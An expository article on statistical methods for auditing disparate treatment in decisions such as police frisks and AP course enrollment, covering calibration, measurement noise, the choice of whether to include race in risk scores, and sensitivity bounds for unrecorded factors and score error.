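Calibration in the population as a whole isn't enough. Suppose each group has 100 applicants with R-hat = 0.7, but 80% of those in group 0 would repay and only 60% of those in group 1, so the score is right on average. A lender that approved each applicant with a probability equal to their true chance of repaying would approve about 80 people in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The auditor would then report a gap of about 20 points between people who had the same score but different chances of repaying.

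Auditors can check calibration only where they know the outcome, as in both New York studies. In the earlier bank-balance example, the score of 0.9 matched the repayment rate of approved borrowers in each group, but the average chance of repayment across all applicants was 78% in group 0 and 69% in group 1.

A score can also be calibrated for everyone and still be too coarse. Suppose that every applicant in group 0 with R-hat = 0.6 has a true chance of 0.6. In group 1, half the applicants with that score have a true chance of 0.9 and half have 0.3, which also averages 0.6. A lender that approves everyone with a true chance of at least 0.7 will approve none of these applicants in group 0 and half of them in group 1. The auditor finds a 50-point gap in approval rates, although the lender applied the same cutoff to everyone. To avoid this error, an auditor needs enough detail to distinguish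 people whom there is good reason to treat differently.

### Two kinds of error in the score

Random errors can create a gap even when they average out to zero in both groups. Let

R-hat = R + e,

where the error e is unrelated to the true score or to group. Statisticians call this classical noise. The reliability of R-hat is the share of its variance within a group that comes from true differences in R. Suppose that the chance of selection rises in a straight line with the true score, in the same way for both groups:

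Pr(A = 1 | R) = a + bR.

The true like-for-like gap is zero. But a linear regression of selection on group and R-hat gives

spurious gap = b × (1 − reliability) × (difference in group means).

With a slope b of 1, a reliability of 0.8, and group means of 0.7 and 0.5, the spurious gap is 1 × (1 − 0.8) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

The cause is regression to the mean. A member of group 0 with R-hat = 0.6 is below the group's average of 0.7, so the error has probably pushed the estimate down. If scores follow a bell curve, the true chance for such people averages 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62. A member of group 1 with the same R-hat is above that group's average of 0.5, and the true chance for such people averages 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. The system responds to this real difference of 4 percentage points, and the auditor mistakes the response for unequal treatment.

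Classical noise would bias the two New York studies in opposite directions. Black students had lower average preparedness than White students, so noise would exaggerate their disadvantage in enrollment. White pedestrians had a higher average risk of carrying a weapon than Black pedestrians, so noise would make officers seem harsher toward White pedestrians at equal scores and hide part of the disparity against Black pedestrians. The effect on the police results was probably small, since the average risks differ by only 1.2 percentage points. Even with a slope of 6, which would take the frisk rate from 40% at zero risk to 100% at a risk of 10%, a reliability of 0.8 implies an error of about 1.4 points, compared with a raw gap of 13 points.

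Errors of another kind can be harmless. Suppose R-hat is the true average of R among people with the same group and recorded covariates:

R-hat = E[R | Z, C].

True scores now scatter around the estimate, the reverse of what happens with classical noise. In both groups, people with R-hat = 0.6 have an average true score of 0.6. If selection depends only on the true score and follows the straight line above, both groups have a selection rate of a + 0.6b, so the auditor correctly finds no gap, no matter how little detail the covariates contain.

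This result depends on the straight line and on nothing else influencing selection. With a cutoff, a calibrated average can still mislead if true scores are more spread out in one group, as in the 0.9-and-0.3 example. If the system also favors homeowners for reasons unrelated to repayment, the gap is real, but the estimate of it may be too large or too small, because the share of homeowners among people with the same R-hat need not match the share among people with the same R.

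A model trained on outcomes tends to predict averages, so its errors are closer to the harmless kind. But it can be calibrated in each group only if its inputs capture whatever differs between the groups. Suppose its only input is a test result with a reliability of 0.8, and the groups again have means of 0.7 and 0.5. The model must give the same R-hat to two applicants from different groups with the same test result, even though their true chances differ by 4 points on average. Adding group membership to the model removes this error. An applicant from group 1 would then need a test result 0.05 higher than an applicant from group 0 to receive the same R-hat.

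### Whether to include race in the score

That correction judges individuals partly by their group's average, which is uncomfortable. The New York researchers took opposite approaches to this.

In their original analysis, Jung and colleagues included race and gender in the model of weapon risk. They argued that leaving out a protected characteristic that predicts the outcome can produce poor estimates. For example, they point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model without gender overestimates women's risk. An auditor of release decisions who relied on such a model would compare women with men who were more likely to reoffend. Judges who released more of the women because of their lower risk would then appear to favor them. Jung and colleagues note that this is close to what economists call statistical discrimination.

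Souto-Maior and Shroff left race out of their model so that unequal treatment in the AP classroom would not count as lower preparedness. If the model included race, its forecast for Black students would partly reflect how they would be treated after enrolling, and a school that kept them out could seem to be acting on their preparation.

Removing race may not solve the problem, since other inputs, such as the student's school, can carry some of the same information. Among students who took an AP mathematics exam, 40% of Black students and 64% of White students passed. If unequal treatment in class accounts for part of that difference, the model may underestimate Black students' preparedness. Souto-Maior and Shroff acknowledge that the true disparity in enrollment would then be larger than their estimate. They expect the effect to be modest, because outside examiners grade the exams and any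 one class is only one influence on performance.

The disagreement is about how to define R. R predicts what would happen under present conditions if it includes race, and roughly approximates what would happen if conditions after selection did not depend on race if it leaves race out. An auditor who suspects that the institution lowers one group's chances after selecting them has good reason to leave race out. If the outcome depends mainly on circumstances the institution does not control, including race gives a fairer account of what the decision maker faced. Bias in how the outcome was recorded affects both versions.

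In the police data, the choice made little difference. For a later version of the study, Jung and colleagues refitted the model without race. Each group's average estimated risk and the model's AUC did not change. The predictions remained close to the observed rate of weapon recovery in each group, and officers still frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than White pedestrians of comparable risk. Since the enrollment model was already well calibrated by race among exam takers, adding race would probably have changed little for those students. An auditor can easily fit the score both ways and has to choose between the definitions only if the results differ.

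### The score depends on the information behind it

Even a perfectly estimated R is a probability given certain information, not a fixed property of a person, so better information about the same person would change it.

Suppose half the applicants in each group are qualified. In group 0, the system's inputs identify the qualified people perfectly, so R is 1 for half the applicants and 0 for the rest. In group 1, the inputs contain no information about who is qualified, so R is 0.5 for everyone. If the system selects anyone with R of at least 0.6, it selects half of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

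The raw gap is 50 percentage points, but no member of group 0 has the same score as any member of group 1. The system therefore has not treated people from different groups with equal scores differently, and the like-for-like gap is undefined.

A regression would still produce an estimate, but it would depend on how the auditor assumes selection changes with the score. A straight line and a step at 0.6 both fit the data perfectly. The straight line for group 0 runs from 0% at R = 0 to 100% at R = 1, so the expected rate at R = 0.5 is 50%. The actual rate in group 1 is zero, so the estimated gap is 50 points. With the step, the expected rate at R = 0.5 is zero, and so is the estimated gap.

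Now suppose the system's decisions stay the same, but the auditor obtains better information that identifies the qualified people in group 1. R is now 1 or 0 for everyone in both groups. Among qualified people, the system selects everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, a gap of 100 points. Among unqualified people there is no gap, so the average gap is 50 points.

Jung and colleagues define the true R using the system inputs X, the information on which the decision was based. That definition is reasonable for judging whether a decision maker used the available information fairly, but it favors an institution that collects informative data about one group and poor data about another. A plaintiff with that complaint might do better at the third step of a Title VII claim, by proposing better inputs as an alternative with less adverse effect. Jung and colleagues ask a similar question about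 policing and other areas of criminal justice, namely whether policymakers must adopt a more accurate risk tool if it would reduce racial disparities. In 2019 they found that courts had largely left the role of efficiency unsettled.

Score ranges can also fail to match in less extreme ways. Jung and colleagues describe a bank that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Its White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and its Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The example shows that a higher repayment rate among Black borrowers, 99% against 95%, need not mean that the bank held them to a stricter standard.

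In the same example, comparing people with equal scores is difficult because only the applicants with a 50% chance have exact counterparts in the other group. An auditor who puts everyone between 90% and 100% in a single bin will correctly find no gap, because the bank happens to treat 95% and 99% alike. If the cutoff were 97%, the auditor would find a 100-point gap in the same bin, even though the rule ignores race.

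### Aims that the outcome leaves out

Two people with an equal chance of success are alike only if success is the decision's sole legitimate aim. Jung and colleagues give the example of a weapon near a school. If recovering that weapon is worth more than recovering one elsewhere, an officer could reasonably frisk a pedestrian near the school at a lower chance of finding a weapon.

An auditor could replace R with a measure of the decision's total value, but would then have to say how much more a weapon near a school matters. It is easier to keep R and add location to the second regression, as the police study did at the cost of some included-variable bias:

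logit Pr(A = 1 | C, R, V) = θ_C + g(R) + λV,

where V stands for the other factors that may affect the value of a frisk and λ for their coefficients.

In the later version of their study, Jung and colleagues also divided the city's 76 precincts into three groups by the share of stops that involved non-White pedestrians. They found broadly similar disparities in all three groups, although the result was least secure in the precincts with the highest share. Differences in policing between mostly White and mostly non-White areas therefore don't appear to explain the overall gap.

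Some decisions need two scores. R describes what would happen if the system selected a person. That is enough for frisks, because officers find no weapon if they do not search, and for loans, because a rejected applicant has nothing to repay. Bail is different because a defendant may miss court whether or not the judge requires bail. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of missing court if released without bail, and requiring bail would lower the chance to 5% for one and 25% for the other. A judge has a stronger reason to require bail for the first, but a score based only on release without bail treats the two as alike. Jung and colleagues note that their method can be extended to adjust for both possible outcomes.

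Hansen's score, which predicts the outcome without treatment, has the same limitation in medical studies. *β-Intact-VAE* (2021) notes that it also works for the outcome with treatment only if the treatment effect does not vary with patients' characteristics. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) describes a generalized score that pairs the untreated outcome with the treatment effect. In an audit of a tutoring program or a hospital's extra-care scheme, the equivalent pair would be each person's expected outcome without help and the expected benefit from it.

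Other aims are harder to turn into a score. The US Institute of Medicine defines a health care disparity as a difference in treatment that neither health status nor patient preference justifies. Two patients with identical medical needs may want different treatments, and Li and Li report that researchers have no agreed way to measure such preferences. Motivation in the enrollment study poses the same difficulty. An auditor can state which aims the score covers but cannot determine from the data whether other aims deserve weight.

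### When the groups' curves cross

Even a perfect score for the right aim may not give a single answer, because the gap between two groups can change direction as the score rises, as it did between Black and Hispanic pedestrians in the police data.

Some invented frisk rates show how much then depends on the average:

| | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 55% | −5 points |
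| High risk | 70% | 60% | +10 points |

If 80% of pedestrians are low-risk, the average difference is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = −2 points, and Hispanic pedestrians appear worse off. If the two risk levels are equally common and officers behave the same way as before at each level, the average is +2.5 points, and Black pedestrians appear worse off.

Δ averages over the whole population, but an auditor could instead average over the distribution of scores in one group, or concentrate on scores that are common in both. Jung and colleagues point out that if the groups had very different distributions, with most Hispanic pedestrians low-risk and most Black pedestrians high-risk, a majority of each group could correctly say they were treated more harshly than equally risky members of the other.

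The choice of population also matters when the gap is not known to reverse. Li and Li compared medical spending by White and Asian adults in a 2009 US survey, adjusting for health, age, sex and marital status. White adults spent $2,167 more when the comparison represented the combined sample, $2,310 more when it represented the White adults, and $1,227 more when it gave most weight to people whose characteristics were common in both groups.

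The three estimates differ in reliability as well as in the populations they cover. Many people in the sample, particularly Asian adults, had few close counterparts in the other group, and substantial differences in health remained after adjustment in the two larger estimates. Their standard errors were about five times that of the $1,227 estimate. Li and Li favor the estimate for people with counterparts in both groups. It is more reliable, but it gives little weight to the people who are hardest to compare, and an auditor may be most worried about those people.

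A rule that doesn't mention race may still help some members of a racial group and harm others. Discussions of disparate impact often assume that a policy either helps or harms a whole group, an idea Jung and colleagues see in the Supreme Court's phrase "built-in headwinds" in *Griggs*. Jung and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had found a reversal like the one between Black and Hispanic pedestrians, although they cite research on college admissions in which the preference for minority applicants was strongest among those with SAT scores between 1200 and 1300.

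The reversal in the police data also calls for some caution. Jung and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each race, and average estimated risk was below 2% for both groups, so the high-risk ends of the curves probably depend on relatively few stops. An auditor who finds such a pattern can report the gap in each band of scores and the number of people from each group in that band. Readers can then see which bands have little data and choose their own weights for them.

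## Bounding an unrecorded factor with a model of its effects

The estimated gaps at equal scores in both New York studies rely on ignorability, which fails if officers or schools act on something the records leave out. Jung and colleagues point out that, in the police data, the pedestrians whom officers frisked may have been riskier than unfrisked pedestrians with identical forms. A model fitted to frisks would then overstate the risk of the unfrisked, and if it did so more in one group than in another, the like-for-like gap would also be wrong.

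Both New York teams treat the missing information as a single yes-or-no factor, u. They make assumptions about how common u is and how strong its effects are, then recalculate the gap as if they had recorded u. They repeat this for many combinations of assumptions, and the lowest and highest results form the sensitivity bound.

### A hidden factor with three parameters

The model comes from a 1983 paper by Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin, reprinted as Rubin and Rosenbaum (2006), *Assessing Sensitivity to an Unobserved Binary Covariate in an Observational Study*. Doctors do not assign patients to treatments at random, so sicker patients may be more common in one treatment group. Earlier statisticians had worked out when an unrecorded yes-or-no characteristic could account for all of a treatment's apparent effect. Rosenbaum and Rubin instead re-estimated the effect under several sets of assumptions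 about the characteristic, using a study of coronary artery disease as their example.

An audit uses the same three parameters. The prevalence, q, is the share of people for whom u = 1. The other two are the factor's effects on selection, α, and on the outcome, δ, both measured in log-odds. Among people with the same group and recorded covariates, whom it is convenient to call a cell,

logit Pr(A = 1 | C, Z, u) = γ + αu

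logit Pr(Y = 1 | C, Z, u) = β + δu.

The intercepts γ and β give the log-odds of selection and of success for people without the factor, and they differ from cell to cell. The model replaces ignorability with a weaker assumption,

Y ⊥ A | C, Z, u.

Selection may carry information about the outcome among people with the same recorded covariates, but only because of u.

The auditor cannot estimate q, α or δ from the data, because u was not recorded. Once the auditor chooses values for all three, the data determine γ and β. This method differs from the Γ bound, which limits how far the odds of treatment can differ between two matched people and grew out of Rosenbaum (1987), *Sensitivity Analysis for Certain Permutation Inferences in Matched Observational Studies*.

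### One cell, step by step

For example, the system might select 30% of the 1,000 people in one cell, and 60% of those selected might succeed. An auditor who relies on ignorability would give all 1,000 a score of 0.6. If half of the 1,000 have the hidden factor, and it triples the odds of both selection and success, then q = 0.5 and α = δ = log 3.

The auditor begins with the selection intercept. Let g be the odds of selection without the factor, so that γ = log g and the odds with the factor are 3g. The two selection rates have to average 30%:

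0.5 × g/(1 + g) + 0.5 × 3g/(1 + 3g) = 0.3.

The left side increases with g, so g = 0.233 is the only solution. The system therefore selects 18.9% of people without the factor and 41.1% of people with it.

Bayes' rule then gives the share of selected people who have the factor:

Pr(u = 1 | A = 1) = 0.5 × 0.411 / 0.3 = 0.685.

The same kind of equation yields the outcome intercept. If b is the odds of success without the factor, success rates among the selected have to average 60%:

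0.315 × b/(1 + b) + 0.685 × 3b/(1 + 3b) = 0.6.

The solution is b = 0.719, which gives a 41.8% chance of success without the factor and 68.3% with it. By assumption, these chances also apply to rejected people with the same value of u.

| | Without the factor | With the factor | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Selection rate | 18.9% | 41.1% | 30% |
| Selected | 94 | 206 | 300 |
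| Rejected | 406 | 294 | 700 |
| Chance of success | 0.418 | 0.683 | 0.551 |

The average chance of success is 0.551 across the cell and 0.530 among the rejected. The original score of 0.6 is therefore 0.07 too high for the rejected, whose outcomes are missing.

A simpler formula in *confoundvis* (2026), which presents software for this kind of analysis, gives the same 7 points. It calculates the correction by multiplying the factor's effect on the chance of the outcome by the difference in the factor's prevalence between the two treatment groups. Here the factor raises the chance of success by 26.5 points and is 26.5 points more common among the selected than the rejected (68.5% against 42%), so the correction is 0.265 × 0.265 ≈ 0.07. The correction is small if the factor barely affects the outcome or is about equally common in both groups.

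### From cells to a new gap

With dozens of recorded covariates, almost every person is alone in their cell, so the auditor uses fitted models to estimate the cell's selection and success rates. The success model is the one that produced R-hat. Both teams fitted a new selection model with boosted decision trees. The selection model's AUC was 0.83 for frisks and 0.93 for enrollment.

The auditor doesn't know who has the factor, so each person enters the final regression twice. One copy has u = 0 and a weight of 1 − q, and the other has u = 1 and a weight of q. For someone in the cell above, the first copy has a score of 0.418 and the second 0.683. The modeled chances of selection, 0.189 and 0.411, replace the person's actual decision. The regression then compares groups at equal scores as before. Jung and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as simulating an unlimited number of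 people from the model, with much less computing.

When q, α and δ are all zero, there is no hidden factor, and the procedure should return the original estimate. In the enrollment study, Souto-Maior and Shroff report that it did so for Black students but not for Hispanic or Asian students. They attribute the failure to errors in the modeled chances of enrollment, which the procedure uses in place of the real decisions. Their bands for Hispanic and Asian students therefore combine the influence of a hidden factor with this unrelated modeling error. An auditor can easily run this check before trying other values of q, α and δ.

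### Prevalence has to differ between groups

Lowering the scores of rejected people can leave the gap unchanged. Suppose two groups have the same recorded covariates, and 60% of the selected people in each group succeed. The system selects 40% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. If every score is 0.6, group 1's odds of selection are 0.64 times those of group 0.

Adding a factor that triples both odds leaves the ratio at equal scores at 0.64 if half of each group has it, because the original scores were too high by about the same amount in both groups. If half of group 1 and nobody in group 0 has it, only group 1's scores were too high. Its members' worse prospects explain part of their lower selection rate, and the ratio rises to 0.73. If half of group 0 and nobody in group 1 has it, the ratio falls to 0.57.

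An unrecorded factor is harmless in a group where everyone or no one has it, because it cannot distinguish the selected members from the rejected ones. The largest shifts come when only some members of one group have the factor, while everyone or no one in the other group does.

If the factor affected half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, it would have to multiply both odds by about eight to remove the gap in this example. An auditor's conclusion therefore depends on whether a factor that strong is plausible.

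### How the teams chose log 3

If an auditor sets no limit on the hidden factor's effects, the method supports almost no conclusions. *Sensitivity to exogeneity assumptions in program evaluation*, which applies Rosenbaum and Rubin's approach to social programs, notes that a wide enough range of assumptions reproduces the worst-case bounds, which allow the missing outcomes to take any possible value. Both New York teams capped the effects at log 3, so the factor can at most triple the odds of selection and the odds of the outcome. Tripling the odds raises a 50% chance to 75%, and a 1.5% chance of carrying a weapon to 4.4%.

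Souto-Maior and Shroff based their limit on mathematics grades. They predicted enrollment from whether a student's tenth-grade mathematics average was more than one standard deviation above the mean, along with the student's school and grades in English and science. Students with high mathematics grades had almost three times the odds of enrolling and, among those who had taken both a course and an exam, almost three times the odds of passing. Since mathematics grades should matter as much as anything for success in a mathematics course, they considered it unlikely that a hidden factor would have a stronger effect.

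Jung and colleagues considered several ways to set the limit. An auditor who knows of a particular missing variable may be able to estimate its effect from theory or other data. The auditor could also use the largest effect of any recorded yes-or-no variable in a simple model of the outcome. Jung and colleagues instead hid variables they had and checked how much allowance the analysis then needed.

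Jung and colleagues returned to their artificial population of stops, in which they knew the true odds ratios, and deleted 20 yes-or-no variables covering two sections of the police form that describe the circumstances of a stop. These variables are central to the legal case for a stop and include "fits description", "actions indicative of casing" and "changing direction at sight of officer". The researchers then repeated the analysis with effects of up to log 3, and the resulting bands easily covered the true values for both groups.

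The test is less demanding than it sounds because the estimates were already close to the truth after the deletions, before any allowance for a hidden factor. A much smaller limit might also have passed. Jung and colleagues explain that a factor must be fairly common, and related to weapon risk, to frisks and to race, before it can change the result much. Few of the deleted variables met all of those conditions. Suspicious objects, for instance, predicted weapons but were rare. The test shows that log 3 was enough for 20 items on a police form, but things officers notice and do not write down may matter more.

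The grades benchmark could be too high or too low. Souto-Maior and Shroff left out other measures of mathematical ability, such as state test scores, when they estimated the effect of grades. Some of the apparent effect of grades is probably due to those measures, which the score already includes, and that would make log 3 too high.

But splitting grades into two categories hides much of their effect, because the lower category contains everyone from failing students to fairly good ones. If grades follow a bell curve and the log-odds rise linearly with them, a threefold difference between the two categories implies roughly an elevenfold difference between students two standard deviations above the mean and those two below it.

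One of the study's regressions also includes a recorded yes-or-no variable whose effect exceeds the limit. In the narrower of the two conventional regressions, students who had completed geometry and Algebra II by the end of tenth grade had 4.3 times the odds of enrolling, after adjustment for school, social background and high school mathematics grades. In the fuller regression, the figure was 2.8, just under the limit. The course sequence is not a hidden factor, because the model of preparedness includes it. But its effect shows that an entry requirement can affect enrollment more than high grades do, and a school may have other requirements that are missing from the data.

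### Whether the two effects can have opposite signs

The teams used the same cap but searched different ranges. Jung and colleagues allowed α and δ to run from 0 to log 3, so a factor that made a pedestrian more likely to be carrying a weapon could not make the officer less likely to frisk. They justify this restriction as requiring officers to respond rationally to what they see.

Souto-Maior and Shroff vary both effects from −log 3 to log 3. Two negative effects add no new cases, since swapping the labels of u makes both positive. In the new cases, the factor raises the chance of enrolling and lowers the chance of passing, or the reverse. For example, parents might insist on an advanced class for a struggling child.

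The direction of the two effects matters for people without recorded outcomes. If the factor in the worked cell triples the odds of selection but divides the odds of success by three, the average chance of success is 0.665 among the rejected, which is higher than the 0.6 among the selected. When both effects ran in the same direction, the average among the rejected was 0.530. The police analysis therefore allows for unfrisked pedestrians being less dangerous than their forms suggest, but not more dangerous.

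Effects of opposite sign could also reduce the racial gap. Suppose that officers prefer to frisk people who seem cooperative and that such people are less likely to be armed. The unfrisked would then be riskier than the model predicts. If this were mainly true of Black pedestrians, their real risk would justify some of the extra frisks. Jung and colleagues' results suggest that officers respond poorly to recorded signs of risk, so the assumption that they never respond in the wrong direction to unrecorded ones is somewhat doubtful. A cautious auditor would search over both same-sign and opposite-sign effects, as the enrollment study did.

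### The bands for frisks and enrollment

The ranges and results of the two searches were as follows.

| | Frisks (Jung and colleagues) | AP enrollment (Souto-Maior and Shroff) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on selection and outcome | 0 to log 3 | −log 3 to log 3 |
| Prevalence | 0% to 100%, set separately by race | 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, set separately for White and non-White students |
| Basis for the limit | 20 hidden variables in artificial data | Tenth-grade mathematics grades |
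| Odds ratio with no hidden factor | Black 2.0, Hispanic 1.9 | Black 0.70 |
| With location in the regression | Black 2.0, Hispanic 1.6 | – |
| Sensitivity band | Above 1 for both groups, with or without location | Below 1 for Black students |

In the police study, Black and Hispanic pedestrians remained more likely to be frisked than White pedestrians of equal risk at every confounder setting tried, and this held when the regression also included precinct and type of location. Souto-Maior and Shroff tried 3,025 combinations of α, δ and the two prevalences, and they describe the finding of lower enrollment among equally prepared Black students as robust to substantial confounding. They do not say this about Hispanic students, for whom the procedure did not reproduce the original estimate.

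Treating each race as a single cell, the overall frisk rates of 44% for White pedestrians and 57% for Black pedestrians give a rough idea of how wide the police band could be. If half of the White pedestrians and none of the Black pedestrians have a factor that triples both odds, the average risk among White pedestrians is about 2.3% instead of 2.7%, and the odds ratio for Black pedestrians falls from 2.0 to about 1.5. If the factor is present only among Black pedestrians, the ratio rises to about 2.6. The real search covered many cells and prevalences, so its endpoints will differ, but a threefold factor is evidently too weak to explain a doubling of the odds.

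The enrollment study has less room for error. If enrollment rises with preparedness as steeply as the regression estimated, the disparity behind the 0.70 ratio would disappear once White students' odds of passing were about 1.5 times those of Black students with the same R-hat, for example a 55% chance against 45%. In a cell where 13% of Black students enroll and 40% of Black exam takers pass, a threefold factor present in half of the Black students and none of the White students would produce about two-thirds of that difference in odds. The result holds at the chosen limit, but a somewhat stronger factor could overturn it.

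Each team also extended each end of its band by about two bootstrap standard errors of the original estimate to give the ends confidence intervals. For Black students the standard error was 0.05 in log-odds, so sampling error moves the ends by only about 10%. The assumptions about the hidden factor matter much more than sample size.

### One factor with the same effect on everyone

Real decision makers may respond to many unrecorded things at once, but the model represents them all with a single yes-or-no factor. Wang and Krieger (2005), in *Causal conclusions are most sensitive to unobserved binary covariates*, offer some support for making that factor binary. They studied matched pairs with binary treatment and response, and found that causal conclusions were more sensitive to a binary hidden factor than to one with any other distribution. But their result concerns treatment effects and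 does not automatically carry over to gaps in selection at equal scores.

It also doesn't help an auditor who has set the limit too low. A limit that seems generous for any single factor may be too low for the combined effect of several modest ones. If two unrelated factors each triple the odds, people with both have nine times the odds of people with neither.

Both teams also assumed that the factor has the same effects on everyone. Jung and colleagues report that their estimates did not change substantially in preliminary runs that let α and δ differ by group. But those runs still held the effects constant within each group. In a school, for example, a teacher's recommendation might matter a great deal for a borderline student and hardly at all for the best one.

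Prevalence could differ by race but not by any recorded covariate, so a student with failing grades was as likely to have the factor as a student of the same race with excellent grades. This is implausible for a factor like motivation. It could also make the band too narrow, because a factor concentrated among students with middling preparedness might affect who enrolls more than one spread evenly across the school. The formulas allow all three parameters to vary by cell, but searching over every pattern would take far more computing and require the auditor to justify many more assumptions.

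Because students have to take an exam as well as a course, the enrollment model also assumes that the hidden factor does not affect who takes the exam among enrolled students with the same recorded covariates. About 12% of enrolled students took no exam, and Black students were more likely than White students to skip it. If students who expect to fail tend to skip the exam, then even among enrolled students, those who take it are more likely to pass than those who skip it would have been. Souto-Maior and Shroff note that a more detailed analysis could relax this assumption.

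The hardest problem is that these studies take every benchmark from recorded variables. Institutions record some things because they matter, so a hidden factor may well be weaker than the strongest recorded one. But they also leave out some things that matter because those are hard to put on a form, such as an officer's impression of a pedestrian or a teacher's view of a student.

Health researchers also have to account for unrecorded factors. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Heath Disparity Research* (2020) estimates how much of the difference in cardiovascular health between Black women and White men a change in intermediate factors would remove. An unrecorded factor as strongly related to health as age would reduce that estimate to zero only if the factor's prevalence differed by about 80 percentage points between the two groups. A difference of 39 points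 would make the estimate statistically insignificant. The paper cautions that an unrecorded factor could have a stronger association than any recorded factor used for comparison.

The effects of the hidden factor in the earlier bank-balance example are well above the limit of log 3. A healthy balance multiplied the odds of repaying by six, and its effect on selection was infinite because the system approved everyone who had one and nobody else. Human deciders rarely apply an unrecorded factor so strictly, but an automated system can, so a limit based on decisions by police officers or schools may be too low for an automated system.

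Souto-Maior and Shroff acknowledge that nobody can know the structure or influence of unmeasured factors. An auditor can make the assumptions easier to judge by reporting both the band for a chosen limit and the smallest effect that would eliminate the gap. Readers who know the institution can then decide whether a factor of that strength is likely. Jung and colleagues later dropped the model of u and set a limit on the average error in the score instead.

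## Bounding the error in the score itself, and other sensitivity models

The binary-factor model depends on several assumptions that few people outside statistics could judge. In the final version of their study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on July 20, 2026, Jung and colleagues instead use a single number, the average score error, epsilon (ε). The auditor assumes that the true scores differ from the estimated ones by at most ε on average and calculates how much the gap could change.

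### The optimization problem

The 2026 version measures the gap in percentage points, using the linear regression

Pr(A = 1 | C, R) = β_C + β_R R.

Each group has its own intercept, β_C, and all groups share the slope, β_R. The difference between two groups' intercepts is the like-for-like gap. Selection rates rarely follow a straight line, so the researchers tested the regression on 100 artificial datasets built from the police records, with true rates that followed curves. The estimates were close to the true gaps, with slight errors in both directions.

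The regression needs the true scores, but the auditor has only R-hat. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, therefore let every person's true score vary and search for the values that make the gap as large or as small as possible, subject to three conditions:

(1/n) Σ |R_i − R-hat_i| ≤ ε

average of R_i among selected members of group c = ρ_c, for every group c

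0 ≤ R_i ≤ 1, for every person i.

The condition on selected people keeps the search consistent with outcomes the auditor has already seen. If the decision depended only on the system inputs X, the average true score of a group's selected members should be close to their recorded success rate. For example, the average risk of frisked Black pedestrians must match the share of them who had weapons. Any error in a group's overall average must therefore come from the people the system rejected.

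Jung and colleagues set ρ_c to the average estimated score of the selected members, so that the bound returns the original gap when epsilon is zero. That average equals the success rate if the score is calibrated in each group. The two may differ if the auditor leaves race out of the score, although omitting it barely changed the police estimates.

The limit covers errors from any cause, including missing covariates and a poorly chosen model. The researchers handle sampling error separately by repeating the calculation on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

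### A worked example

In a linear regression of this kind, each group's selection rate equals its intercept plus the slope times its mean score. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

gap = difference in selection rates − slope × difference in mean scores.

Suppose two groups are the same size. The system selects 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and their mean scores are 0.60 and 0.55. If the slope is 1, the gap is

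0.10 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points in favor of group 0.

With the slope held at 1, the gap disappears if the true difference in mean scores is 0.10 instead of 0.05, as it would be if group 1's true mean were 0.50. The selected 40% of group 1 must keep their average score, so the rejected 60% must account for the whole change. Their scores must be too high by an average of 0.05/0.6 = 0.083, or 8.3 points. They make up 30% of the people in the audit, so the average error across everyone is 0.3 × 0.083 = 0.025.

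An epsilon of 0.025, which may sound negligible, is easier to judge when expressed as an 8.3-point error among one group's rejected members. An auditor can ask people who know the system whether rejected applicants from group 1 could be that much weaker than their records suggest. The condition on selected people also limits the possible error when a system rejects few people. If it selected 98% of group 1, the remaining 2% could lower the group's true mean by at most 2 points, even if none of them had any chance of success.

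Holding the slope fixed makes the gap look more secure than it is. The slope depends on the scores too:

slope = (average within-group covariance of selection and score) / (average within-group variance of score).

Lowering the scores of rejected people puts them further below the selected ones, which raises the covariance and usually the slope. With a steeper slope, the difference in scores accounts for more of the difference in selection rates. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group and the errors don't change that spread, an epsilon of about 0.018 is enough to erase the gap. The slope is then about 1.18 and the difference in mean scores about 0.085, and their product accounts for the full 10 points.

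The gap can be zero even when the group means are correct. If the true scores had half the within-group variance of the estimated ones, and the averages for selected and rejected people stayed the same, the slope would be 2 and the gap would be 0.10 − 2 × 0.05 = 0. Classical noise in the score produces this kind of error because it makes the estimates more spread out than the true values. A full search therefore has to cover the spread of the scores as well as their averages.

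### How the algorithm finds the extremes

The police analysis has more than a million unknown scores, and the gap is not a convex function of them, so standard optimization methods could return the wrong answer. The closed form makes the search manageable because, once the auditor assumes an average true score for the rejected members of each group, the group means and the covariance are known. Only the variance of the scores is still unknown, so the extreme gaps occur when the scores are as bunched together or as spread out as epsilon allows.

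To bunch the scores, the algorithm raises the lowest to a floor, lowers the highest to a ceiling, and leaves the rest unchanged. To spread them, it pushes the lowest scores toward 0 and the highest toward 1. It does this for every combination on a grid of possible averages for the rejected groups, and keeps the largest and smallest gaps. With three racial groups and over a million stops, the computation for 100 values of epsilon took a few seconds. The number of combinations multiplies with each added group, so an audit of many groups would take much longer.

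Jung and colleagues released the method as *rar*, a package for the statistical language R. Its main function, sens(), takes each person's group, decision and score, along with the largest epsilon to consider. The documentation includes a simulated example of 1,000 people in two groups, in which members of one group are 10 points more likely to be frisked than members of the other with the same score. The results, in percentage points, include:

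| Epsilon | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 2.2 | 4.7 | 15.1 |
| 3.3 | 1.9 | 17.8 |
| 4.4 | −1.1 | 20.7 |
| 10.0 | −15.1 | 35.4 |

The gap could be zero once epsilon reaches about 4 points. The slope in this simulation is close to 1 and the groups have similar mean scores, so the fixed-slope calculation would have given a threshold of about 5 points.

### The bound for police frisks

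Jung and colleagues report that officers were about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than White pedestrians with the same estimated risk. The raw gaps were 13 and 14 points, and a linear regression on all the recorded covariates gave gaps of only 3 to 4 points.

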